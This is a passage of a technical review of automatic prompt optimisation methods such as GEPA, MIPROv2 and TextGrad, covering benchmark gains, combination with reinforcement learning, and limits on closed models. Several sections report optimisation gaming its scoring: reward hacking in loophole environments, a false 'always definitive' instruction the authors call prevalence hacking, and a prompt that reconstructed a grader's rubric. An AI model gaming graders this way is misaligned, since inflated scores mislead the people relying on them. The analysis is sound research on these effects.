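The comparison with MIPROv2 is fairer, since Agrawal and colleagues matched the two budgets to within about 10%. GEPA's average lead was 7.0 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.6 on GPT-4.1 Mini. The abstract gives a lead of over 10 points, which is true of some individual tasks but not of either average. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, and the six searches cost $86 in total. Prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 gained by optimising for that model directly.

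### Replications and longer training runs

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares GEPA with reinforcement learning that ran until it stopped improving. The experiments used the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B in three environments whose scoring rules contained deliberate loopholes. Reinforcement learning tended to reach a higher score, even though GEPA used optimiser models much stronger than the target, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. But reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the target model. The tasks are unusual, but the result fits a simple reading of the original experiment, that optimising prompts brings faster gains while training the weights eventually brings larger ones.

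Other researchers have reproduced some of GEPA's gains. Gao and colleagues found that GEPA raised Qwen3-4B's score on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1%, but did not raise its score on AIME. They also trained the optimiser model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its prompts worked and keeping the target model's weights fixed. This method scored 39.5% on IFBench, about the same as GEPA.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models with 250 held-out mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek's improvement came mainly from answers that were complete and in the right form, so it is weak evidence of better mathematical ability. Qwen gave more correct answers with GEPA even among calls that finished properly under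 both prompts.

GEPA brought no gain on HotpotQA in the same study. This contradicts the original result less directly than it may seem, because Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question, while the original system had to write its own search queries. GEPA had written its long prompt for that query-writing step.

### Optimising the prompt and the weights together

Prompt optimisation is quick, but a model can learn more through weight training, so several groups have combined the two. Soylu, Potts and Khattab proposed this in 2024 as BetterTogether, and found that optimising both prompts and weights beat optimising either alone. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) extended the approach to GRPO. Its method runs MIPROv2 first and then trains the weights, so reinforcement learning starts from the better rollouts that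 the improved prompts produce.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between GEPA and reinforcement learning throughout training. Every six steps, GEPA updates a set of four or eight prompts for the current weights. For each item, reinforcement learning then samples a group of answers, with an equal number from each prompt. Scores within a group therefore differ because of both sampling luck and prompt quality, and training uses those differences to update the weights.

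On Qwen3 8B, this reached the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third of the steps on two tasks, predicting the output of code and a hard version of HoVer. On mathematics, with a related model, it was 1.4 times faster. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted a curve to each run to estimate where it would level off:

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | Combined with GEPA |
|---|---|---|
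| Predicting code output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| HoVer, hard version | 17.3% | 25.0% |

These ceilings are partly extrapolated, but the combined method's highest measured scores also exceeded those of reinforcement learning alone. GEPA alone levelled off below the combined method. The paper says that prompt optimisation "cannot by itself typically match the performance gains available through updating LLM parameters". This qualifies the subtitle of the earlier GEPA paper, whose lead author, Agrawal, shares equal first authorship of this one with two others.

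Keeping some of the lessons in the prompt also left the weights closer to the original model. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on mathematics, then tried to teach them the hard version of HoVer. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0%, while the model from the combined method learned HoVer almost as well as a model that had not been trained on mathematics.

*P^2O* (2026) combines GEPA with reinforcement learning on training items that are hard for the model, and reports scores 21.5 points above GRPO on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points above on AIME 2025. The optimiser model typically saw fewer than 300 items, under 15% of the hard ones, and the gains appeared on separate competitions, so they probably don't come from answers copied into the prompts.

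Newer methods optimise both the prompt and the model's weights. In *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), a single network generates both, so what it learns for one can help with the other. *WHALE* (2026) searches over the whole program around the model instead of just the prompt. It alternates between training the weights on answers that an automatic checker accepts and searching for a better program with the weights fixed.

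Biddulph and Carroll transferred lessons in the opposite direction, from a model's weights to a prompt. They gave GEPA's optimiser model high-scoring rollouts from a copy of the target model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so that the optimiser could write what the copy had learned into a prompt.

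## Why optimised prompts help and when they do not

In ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA, a language model explains a prompt's errors and then edits the prompt to correct them. The edited prompts often score higher, but this doesn't prove that the explanations were right, because an edit can help for reasons unrelated to the errors it was meant to correct.

### A test of the gradient analogy

Melcer and colleagues tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (December 2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both target and optimiser. The tasks were GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions; Web of Lies, logic puzzles about who is telling the truth; and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented operators.

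Each search started from a one-line prompt and made ten edits, each based on three of 30 training items. The standard version used TextGrad's chain of three requests to write each new prompt. Without validation, the program accepted every new prompt; with validation, it wrote three candidates at a time and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation items. Melcer and colleagues ran 30 searches for each unvalidated configuration and 5 for each validated one.

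| If written criticism worked like a gradient | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer labels in training would lower test accuracy | No significant drop on any of the three tasks |
| The chain of three requests would matter | It beat a single request only on Web of Lies, without validation (p = 0.0037) |
| Many steps on 30 items would overfit | Training accuracy after 100 steps was about the same as after 10 |
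| Long training on wrong labels would teach the wrong answers | The model did not learn them |

The wrong labels were the next option in the list for GPQA, a random answer for the puzzles, and the true answer plus a random number between −10 and 10 for arithmetic. A numerical gradient computed from such labels would push a model towards wrong answers. The optimiser model was told that these wrong answers were correct, but it still wrote prompts about as good as those it wrote with correct labels.

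Leaving out the labels lowered accuracy on Web of Lies in the unvalidated searches. Even a random label shows the optimiser model what kind of answer the task requires, which may be why wrong labels were better than none. On GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, asking the model to improve the prompt, with no training data, also raised accuracy significantly. Feedback led to higher accuracy than this request alone on Multistep Arithmetic and, without validation, on Web of Lies.

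The null results are much weaker evidence for the validated searches. The power of a statistical test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. In the wrong-label comparison, the power to detect a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations was 79% with 30 searches per configuration but only 12% with 5. For an effect of half a standard deviation, it would be about 36% even with 30 searches. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong labels don't cause the collapse they would cause with a numerical gradient, but they could still do moderate harm.

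Long searches can also make a prompt worse without memorising the training answers. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that learned only from errors. Its accuracy rose to 88.9%, then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps. By then the prompt was more than 1,000 tokens long and had accumulated rules for hard items that interfered with easy ones. This is a single example, and Melcer and colleagues looked for a different problem, in which training accuracy keeps rising while test accuracy falls.

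Xu and colleagues also found that, on all three benchmarks they compared, edits based on correct answers did worse than edits based on errors. In one example, an edit based on correct answers lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 38.5%. MAPO did gain from positive feedback, but it tests its candidate prompts and discards the bad ones, whereas Xu and colleagues compared single edits.

Most of the rewriting happens early in a search. *TextResNet* measured how much a HotpotQA prompt changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The change was 0.416 over the first 25 steps and 0.049 over the last 25, when the edits were mainly to formatting and special cases. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the optimiser changed an average of 4.3 of a prompt's five sections in the first round and 1.3 in later rounds. Melcer and colleagues suggest that current models write a fairly complete prompt at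 the first attempt, leaving little for later steps to add.

The edits probably help mostly with the general form of the task. Typical edits tell the model to reason step by step, to avoid answering "unknown", or to keep its answer within the length limit. This advice doesn't depend on the answer to any particular question, so a wrong label in the examples used to optimise the prompt does little harm.

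### A false instruction that raised the score

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies worked because it contained a false claim. Each puzzle asks whether three characters are telling the truth. Occasionally the clues don't settle this for one of them, and the right answer is "unknown". Claude gave this answer too often and was usually wrong when it did.

In this search, a language model called the critic graded the answers. The program used the true answers only to improve the critic's prompt, so the critic could be wrong about a puzzle. On one puzzle, the target model answered "unknown" for all three characters. The critic replied that all three were telling the truth, although one character's status was undetermined. The optimiser model generalised from this and wrote that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

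The finished prompt had eight main sections. Melcer and colleagues tested it with each section removed and with each section alone, and found that the section with this claim was the one that mattered. Searches that used the true answers directly usually produced a softer instruction to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". That advice is correct, but the model often followed it only partly, gave up early and scored lower.

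The false claim can raise the score. Suppose the model answers "unknown" on 40 of 120 puzzles and is right on 10 of them. If a ban on "unknown" makes it work on all 40, it gets those 10 wrong, but its score still rises if it solves more than 10 of the other 30. Some of the improvement is genuine, because the model has to solve those extra puzzles. The rest depends on undetermined puzzles being rare, and the same prompt would do badly on a test with many of them. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking".

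### Format, reasoning, conventions and knowledge

Many gains come from getting the model to produce output in a format it can handle but doesn't use by default. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six optimisers three times each on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below the unoptimised one. But on HelpSteer2, where the model has to evaluate a text against a rubric and return the result in the JSON data format, all six methods improved the average score, and the best raised it from 68.0 to 74.8. Haiku wrote ordinary prose unless told otherwise, and every method that reached 74 had found the same structure. On the other three tasks, which accept free text, the best gains were between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

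The 49% figure understates how often optimisation made the score worse on those three tasks. If all 18 HelpSteer2 runs improved, then 35 of the other 54 runs, or 65%, made the score worse. The searches chose among about 100 candidates using only 20 training questions, so luck played a large part in the choice.

Before a full search, Zhang and colleagues recommend trying 10 to 20 prompts on 20 held-out questions and continuing only if the best gains more than two points. This rule separated their one success from their three failures, but they derived it from the same four tasks. When answers are marked right or wrong, one extra right answer in 20 is a gain of five points, so the best of 20 equally good prompts would usually pass by chance.

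Optimised prompts can also lead the model to reason before it answers. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran three optimisers with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the optimiser model. The starting prompt told Haiku to output only a JSON object. On HotpotQA questions with the relevant paragraphs supplied, the optimised prompts often made Haiku write out its reasoning first, even though they nearly always kept the original instruction. In the table, exact match is the share of answers that match the reference answer word for word.

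| | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200-token limit | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Exact match, 1,024-token limit | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Outputs with reasoning first, 1,024-token limit | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

With the 200-token limit, between 14% and 47% of the outputs under the optimised prompts ended before any answer appeared. The higher limit removed this problem, and MIPROv2 went from worst to best of the three.

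Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately, and reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Some of it may come from shorter answers, because a correct answer written as a full sentence fails the exact-match test. On SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is usually a phrase in a single passage, exact match rose from 0.35 to between 0.72 and 0.78, which is a large gain for reasoning alone to produce on such questions. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the starting prompt already scored 0.908 and the optimisers made almost no difference.

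Prompt optimisation brought no benefit in an experiment that kept the output format fixed. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, optimised prompts for GPT-4o mini averaged between 74.0% and 74.3% on six tasks, compared with 74.5% for the starting prompts. The starting prompts asked for bare answers, such as "True" or "False", and the researchers instructed the optimiser model to preserve that format. This ruled out written reasoning, which may be why the optimised prompts did no better. Adding 100 to 300 solved examples to the prompt instead gave averages of 76.9% to 77.8%, although none of the study's comparisons between top-scoring configurations was statistically significant.

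Some edits explain the conventions of a task, as when ProTeGi's prompts spelled out what annotators meant by a label. Others add knowledge of the subject. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) follows GEPA prompts for GPQA and algebra proofs as they roughly double in length during the search. The algebra prompt came to mention Eisenstein's criterion, a test that can show that a polynomial doesn't factor, and warned about formatting mistakes in the proof-checking language Lean. The GPQA prompt mentioned counting loops in quantum field theory. Such additions can help only if they apply to the test items and the model wouldn't have used the knowledge anyway. A prompt's length doesn't show which additions mattered.

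### Which edits go with better scores

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns across many searches. Their main data are 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2, covering five target models, including GPT-5.2, and 11 datasets. GPT-4o rated every prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant material. For each feature and type of task, Gong and Wen compared the change in accuracy after edits that increased the feature with the change after other edits:

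difference = Σ wTY / Σ wT − Σ w(1 − T)Y / Σ w(1 − T).

Y is the change in accuracy, and T is 1 if the edit increased the feature and 0 otherwise. The weight w corrects for optimisers making different edits to different prompts. It is larger for an edit that was unlikely given the earlier prompt's length, room for improvement and similar properties, which makes the edits with T = 1 and T = 0 more comparable.

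They ran 60 tests on GPT-4o's ratings and 15 on phrases that the edits had inserted. Four associations remained significant after a correction for the number of tests:

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change | Datasets behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant material | Sequential | −0.060 | One, on the last letters of words |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +0.062 | The same one |
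| Phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" | Mathematics | −0.103 | Mostly MultiArith |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −0.083 | Two, with similar results |

The result on brevity is the most consistent of the four, and it fits the idea that reasoning before answering helps. The mathematics result is less secure. The unadjusted difference was −0.277 on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, but −0.019 on GSM8K, where only 14 edits contained such phrases. Optimisers may also add warnings when a prompt is already doing badly, which Gong and Wen give as one reason to treat their results as associations rather than effects of the edits.

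One of the paper's cross-checks is weaker than the paper suggests. It uses the number of words in a prompt as a simple stand-in for irrelevant material. On the sequential task, prompts with more irrelevant material had worse results, but prompts with more words had better ones, by 0.097. The paper nevertheless presents the two measures as agreeing.

### When prompts differ by less than the noise

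A search can't find a better prompt if all its candidates are about equally good, but it will still return a winner. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 36 prompts for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, beat the starting prompt by 0.019, which is less than the lead of about 0.027 that the best of 36 equally good prompts would have by luck alone.

Gao and colleagues use this idea to explain why optimisation works on some tasks and not on others. Suppose a program tests N prompts on one question and runs each prompt M times. Prompt n has a true chance pₙ of producing the right answer, and its score is the fraction of its M answers that are right. The expected variance of the N scores is

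(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average of the true chances. The term with M in it is noise from the randomness of the answers, and more runs reduce it. The other term comes from real differences between the prompts, which are what the search needs to detect.

Here are two made-up sets of four prompts, with 30 runs each:

| | Prompts that differ a lot | Prompts that hardly differ |
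|---|---|---|
| True accuracies | 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% | 48%, 49%, 51%, 52% |
| Variance from real differences | 0.0125 | 0.00025 |
| Variance from noise | 0.0059 | 0.0062 |
| Chance that the best prompt outscores the worst, counting a tie as half | 99% | 62% |

To separate the prompts on the right as reliably as those on the left, the program would need about 1,600 runs of each.

Testing on more questions also reduces the noise, but it can shrink the differences between prompts too. Suppose prompt A gives the right answer 90% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on another, and prompt B does the reverse. The prompts are 80 points apart on each question, but both average 50% across the two, so neither is better overall.

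Gao and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 16 prompts each for IFBench and the AIME mathematics competition, and collected 128 answers to every question under every prompt. The real differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench, which sets strict rules for the form of an answer, but smaller than the noise on AIME. Adding more questions lowered the ratio of real differences to noise on AIME but left it about the same on IFBench, because a prompt that helps with one IFBench question tends to help with others.

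The p1 method trains the optimiser model only on the questions where accuracy varies most from prompt to prompt. Using two of the 30 questions from AIME 2024, it found a prompt that raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026. Training on all 30 questions produced a prompt that reached only 47.2% on AIME 2025. The prompt found with two questions contains nothing specific to them. It tells the model to write down an unedited stream of thought, including doubts and dead ends, without skipping steps.

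The method is sensitive to the choice of questions. Another pair gave 50.1% on AIME 2025, and one question used alone gave 45.0%, worse than no optimisation. On IFBench, using fewer questions lowered the test score. The gain on AIME 2025 shrank to 1.4 points with Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model that writes out long reasoning by default. The version of Qwen3-4B in the experiment does not reason at length by default, so it may have gained mainly because the prompt made it reason for longer.

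### Missing knowledge, output limits and formatting errors

Even a large and reliable search can fail if wording can't solve the problem. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, argue that a prompt can correct formatting errors and misunderstood instructions, but can't make up for knowledge the model lacks or for an output limit that cuts the answer off. A prompt can contain facts, but the optimiser model has to know them, and each has to be useful for items the search hasn't seen.

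Their main target model was qwen3.8-flash, a 2026 model that reasons before it answers. On 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, five approaches, some with optimisation and some without, scored between 85.3% and 86.8%. GEPA proposed edits for 28 rounds and accepted none. On a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, all six approaches tied. GEPA added rules about chemical notation and perturbation theory to its prompt, but they did not improve results on the held-out questions.

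The ties don't establish that missing knowledge was the cause. On the Humanity's Last Exam subset, each approach got 2 or 3 of 30 questions right, so the test could have detected only a very large gain. A further round with 100 questions also found no significant difference between GEPA and the starting prompt (p = 0.219).

GEPA's failure on GPQA could come partly from its filter, which rejects every edit when the current prompt already gets the whole batch right. If the search used GEPA's usual batches of three, a model with 87% accuracy would get the whole batch right about 66% of the time. A test in which the prompt supplied the relevant facts would give better evidence of whether missing knowledge was the obstacle.

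When Yang and Li limited each answer to 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15, and none of the six approaches improved it. A model that reasons at length probably uses up 150 tokens before it reaches an answer, whatever the prompt. A prompt can still help when the limit is less severe. Some prompts in Melcer and colleagues' searches told the model to be concise so that it would finish within the limit. Han and Kim's optimised prompts more than doubled exact match on HotpotQA even though many answers were cut off.

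Optimisation also sometimes sharply lowered scores on one of Yang and Li's tasks, analysing financial information. One of their own search methods started from general rules about the model's strengths and weaknesses. In three of five runs, it produced prompts that scored between 0.13 and 0.15, compared with 0.67 for the unoptimised prompt. Most of these experiments used only 5 items for the search, 8 for validation and 20 for the final test, so a search could easily settle on a bad prompt.

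### A prompt that reconstructed the grading rubric

GEPA did find a gain when Yang and Li ran it on the same financial task with gpt-6 as the target, but ESPO, another optimiser, found none. The reported gain is 0.14, but the scores in the main text are 0.704 before optimisation and 0.891 after, a gain of 0.19. The 0.14 figure matches a second run of the same optimised prompt, which scored 0.844.

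The optimised prompt contained a block of style rules that closely matched the scoring program. The rules required one of two templates for the summary and particular names for the metrics. GEPA derived them from feedback that scored each part of the rubric separately. When Yang and Li removed the block, the score fell from 0.844 to 0.809. They therefore attribute about 0.035 of the gain to gaming the grader and the other 0.105 to better instructions for the analysis.

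This division is very uncertain. The test had 20 items, and two runs of an identical prompt differed by 0.047, more than the whole amount attributed to gaming. Removing the style rules also lowered the accuracy part of the score from 0.687 to 0.617, while the format part stayed perfect. The rules therefore affected either the content of the analysis or what the grader recognised as correct.

Whether this counts as gaming is also debatable. If the people who use the summaries want one of those templates, the original prompt was incomplete and GEPA added what was missing. If the template only helps with the grader, the higher score overstates how much the analysis improved.

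A capable optimiser model may not need separate scores to work out what a grader rewards. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) tested the ReAPO method on PUPA, the privacy task, where the grader combines the quality of an answer with how much private information leaks. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, ReAPO scored 93.1% when the feedback gave the two judgments separately and 85.3% when it gave only the combined score. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimiser, it scored 93.3% with only the combined score, apparently because the model could infer from the outputs where the balance between quality and privacy was wrong.

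### Strong models that did improve

Optimised prompts can help strong models, despite the null results on qwen3.8-flash. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used GEPA on MEDEC, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell correct medical notes from those with exactly one wrong sentence. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.5% for GPT-5 and from 57.8% to 69.0% for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The test had 925 notes, so sampling error on a difference between two scores is only about 2 points. Two doctors had scored 79.6% and 71.6% on the same benchmark.

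The feedback in this experiment was unusually informative because it included the wrong sentence and its correction. Results on notes from a different source suggest that the gain didn't come mainly from medical facts GEPA could have collected from this feedback. All the training notes came from a part of the dataset based on exam questions, where GPT-5 improved from 72.0% to 81.6%. On real hospital notes, which weren't in the training set, it improved more, from 57.6% to 72.9%. A better general description of what counts as an error would explain this more easily than facts about particular exam cases. Annotators inserted the errors in both parts, so that description might not apply to the mistakes doctors actually make.

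Myles and colleagues were surprised that the largest models had some of the largest gains, because one might expect them to depend less on the prompt. The two smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, scored between 51% and 54% with or without optimisation.

A model's general strength is therefore a poor guide to whether optimisation will help it. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compared six optimisers on chess puzzles with eight target models. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark showed no significant gain. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below Luna and Muse Spark before optimisation and above them afterwards. The weakest models stayed far behind even when they improved.

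## What changes when the model is closed

A closed model's provider decides what a prompt search can send and receive. Some methods work with answers alone, while others can't run at all:

| Method | What it needs from the target model | On a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, prefix tuning, AutoPrompt | Weights, to compute derivatives | Can't run |
| Black-box tuning | An interface that accepts embeddings and returns probabilities | Can't run if the interface accepts only text |
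| APE, ranking prompts by log-probability | The probability of the right answer | Runs on some models |
| InstructZero, INSTINCT, PRESTO | Final answers, plus a separate open-weight model | Runs |
| APE, ranking prompts by accuracy; OPRO, EvoPrompt, ProTeGi, MIPROv2 | Final answers | Runs |
| TextGrad, Trace, GEPA | Final answers and, ideally, the reasoning behind them | Runs, but has less to learn from if the reasoning is hidden |

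Without derivatives, a program can estimate the effect of a prompt edit only by running the model. A search like AutoPrompt's would need at least one rollout for each candidate replacement token.

### Losing the token probabilities

Some closed models return token probabilities, usually as logarithms and only for the few most likely tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) obtained them from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but left out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family because their interfaces did not provide them to users.

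Whether GPT-5 returns log-probabilities seems to depend on the version and settings. In the OpenAI developer forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, but getting an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed JSON structure. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the API's error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, users can turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If log-probabilities are still unavailable with reasoning on, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't return them under any settings.

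Companies have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

To see what a search loses, suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" and the model can only answer yes or no:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
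|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 45% | 49% |
| log P(yes) − log P(no) | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Most likely answer | no | no |
| Score for that answer | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two logarithms is the log-odds, which turns positive when "yes" becomes the more likely answer. Prompt B is close to that point, so a program with access to probabilities would keep B and edit it further. A program with access only to the answers would score both prompts 0 and have no basis for choosing between them.

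Repeated sampling can recover the lost information, but it takes many runs. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, the standard error of the difference after n runs of each prompt is √((0.45 × 0.55 + 0.49 × 0.51)/n). Reducing this to 2 percentage points, half the true difference, takes about 1,240 runs of each prompt.

Probabilities would help less with a model that reasons before it answers. By the end of its reasoning, such a model often gives nearly all the probability to one answer. Most of the uncertainty is in which line of reasoning it follows.

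### Hidden reasoning and hidden instructions

OpenAI's documentation lists a setting that generates a summary of a model's reasoning. A summary may leave out the step where the model went wrong, which is the information GEPA's optimiser model most needs. GEPA's gains on GPT-4.1 Mini don't show how well the method works when reasoning is hidden, because that model is closed but has no hidden reasoning.

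Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, measured how much the reasoning text helps. They ran four small open-weight models on programming tasks with reasoning on and off, and collected the items where switching reasoning changed whether the answer was right. Two GPT-5.4 models then turned those cases into short "advisory prompts". With reasoning off, these prompts raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across 16 combinations of model and task.

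When the GPT-5.4 models saw both final answers and their scores but not the reasoning, the resulting prompts scored 2.9 points lower on average. The two averages come from slightly different test items, but the reasoning text seems to account for most of the gain. Its effect varied widely, from a gain of 13 points for Qwen3-4B on one task to a loss in 3 of the 16 combinations. Only five of the differences were individually significant.

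A tester may also not know about system prompts and safety filters the provider has added. If one of these blocks an answer, the optimiser model may treat the refusal as a failure of understanding and write explanations that can't help. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the system prompt partly so they can tell a safety constraint from a lack of ability.

Some sampling settings are fixed too. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) could not set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, for o3 and o4-mini on Microsoft's Azure service, so they ran each test several times and averaged the results.

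### Limits on calls and the cost of long prompts

This repetition uses up calls. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can stop evaluators from collecting enough results for statistical significance. Faisal and colleagues also ran GEPA on their tasks, and its 80 searches made 124,468 calls to the target models, or about 1,560 per search. Those models ran locally, but a provider would have charged for every call.

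A longer finished prompt also raises the cost of every later request. GEPA's prompts were on average 701 tokens longer than the starting prompts, and the advisory prompts were 56 tokens longer, although the two methods were equally accurate on average. At the study's GPT-5.4-mini price of $0.75 per million input tokens, the extra text would cost about $526 per million requests with GEPA and $42 with the advisory prompts, before any discount for reusing the same text.

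### A model that changes during the search

A search compares scores collected over hours or days, and the comparison is valid only if the model stays the same. Yang and Li used gpt-6 through a commercial gateway, a service that passes requests to models run by other companies. When they audited their calls, they found that the gateway had silently sent requests to an unidentified fallback model during outages. The fallback model produced the results for five conditions of their experiment. Another service advertised an independent frontier model that turned out to be qwen3.8-flash under a different name.

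Each response includes a field naming the model that produced it. Yang and Li's program recorded this field on every call and stopped with an error if it didn't match the expected name. This check caught three more reroutings in later runs, and the researchers excluded all results whose source they couldn't verify. The check works only if the gateway fills in the field accurately, and it can't detect a change to a model that keeps its name.

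Yang and Li may also have encountered such a change. One prompt scored 0.873 on GPQA Diamond and 0.650 about 48 hours later, with 74 questions changing in one direction and 6 in the other. Later probes matched the original behaviour, so Yang and Li attribute the drop to a temporary change by the provider, though they inferred this from the scores.

Smaller shifts are harder to notice. In the same study, repeated scores for one prompt stayed within 0.007 of each other on the same day but drifted by 0.028 between days. A tester who scores the starting prompt on Monday and the optimised one on Wednesday could mistake nearly 3 points of drift for improvement. Yang and Li avoided this by making every comparison within a single day.

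Providers document other changes. OpenAI says the name "gpt-5.6" is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and it could later point the alias at a different model. Requesting a dated version avoids this only until OpenAI withdraws that version. OpenAI plans to shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, after which no one outside the company will be able to repeat a search on it.

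### Whether a prompt works on another model

A tester with limited access could tune a prompt on an open model, or reuse one from last year, and apply it to the closed model. The transferred prompt might beat the closed model's starting prompt but still fall short of one tuned for that model. Wang and colleagues measure the shortfall as

gap = A(new model, old model's best prompt) − A(new model, its own best prompt),

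where A is accuracy. If the searches really found the best prompts, the gap can never be positive, so a negative gap doesn't mean that the transferred prompt did any harm.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.7% with the best prompt for GPT-5 and 79.5% with its own. GPT-5 scored 97.0% with Llama's best prompt and 99.4% with its own. Wang and colleagues also report that o3 scored 92.3% with a prompt from GPT-4o and 98.4% with one tuned for o3. But they say that the GPT-4o prompt "can also be viewed as a default prompt", so this gap may show the benefit of tuning more than a failure to transfer.

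Their method, PromptBridge, tunes prompts for both models on practice tasks and has GPT-5 describe how the two sets of prompts differ. GPT-5 then uses that description to adapt prompts for new tasks. On HumanEval, this raised Llama's score to 79.9%, but OpenAI's general-purpose prompt optimiser reached 78.7% without the description. The description mattered more for o3 on CodeContests, a set of harder problems. PromptBridge raised o3's score there from 48.6% to 56.4%, while the general-purpose optimiser lowered it to 31.9%.

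Chlenski and colleagues ran GEPA separately for 11 models on a task where the model judges whether one text follows from another, then tried each optimised prompt on the other ten models. Accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower than with those models' starting prompts, and about 90% of the answers stayed the same. When they gave all the models the same new prompts, the shifts in log-odds were almost unrelated from one model to another, with an average r² of 0.09. There is therefore little reason to expect an edit that corrects one model's errors on this task to correct another's.

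Advisory prompts transferred better. Faisal and colleagues swapped them among their four models and measured the change from the starting prompt, in percentage points:

| Programming task | With the model's own advisory prompt | With another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which error a program raises | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| Writing code | +3.6 | +2.7 |
| Predicting a program's input | +3.5 | −0.7 |
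| Predicting a program's output | +0.8 | −0.7 |

Across all the tests, transferred prompts raised scores by 1.3 points and the models' own prompts raised them by 3.5. Prompts from the larger of two Gemma models raised the smaller one's score by 4.2 points, but prompts from the smaller model lowered the larger one's score by 2.4.

A transferred prompt corrected 47% of the new model's errors on items the source model had solved, but 21% of its errors on items both models had failed. The prompt may contain what a model needs to solve the items the source model solved. Luck could also explain part of the difference, because those items are probably easier and each model answered only once, with some randomness.

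Optimised prompts don't always transfer between models in the same family. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best templates for one model were not the best for related models. But in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions tuned on a "Flash" model raised the more capable "Pro" model's score from 72.5% to 80% on one reasoning task. The Flash model reached 91% with its optimised prompt, so the Pro model could probably have improved further with instructions tuned on it directly.

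The content of a prompt may explain much of this variation. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transferred reliably, while rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting needed adapting. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, perhaps because they explained tasks that the starting prompts had barely described.

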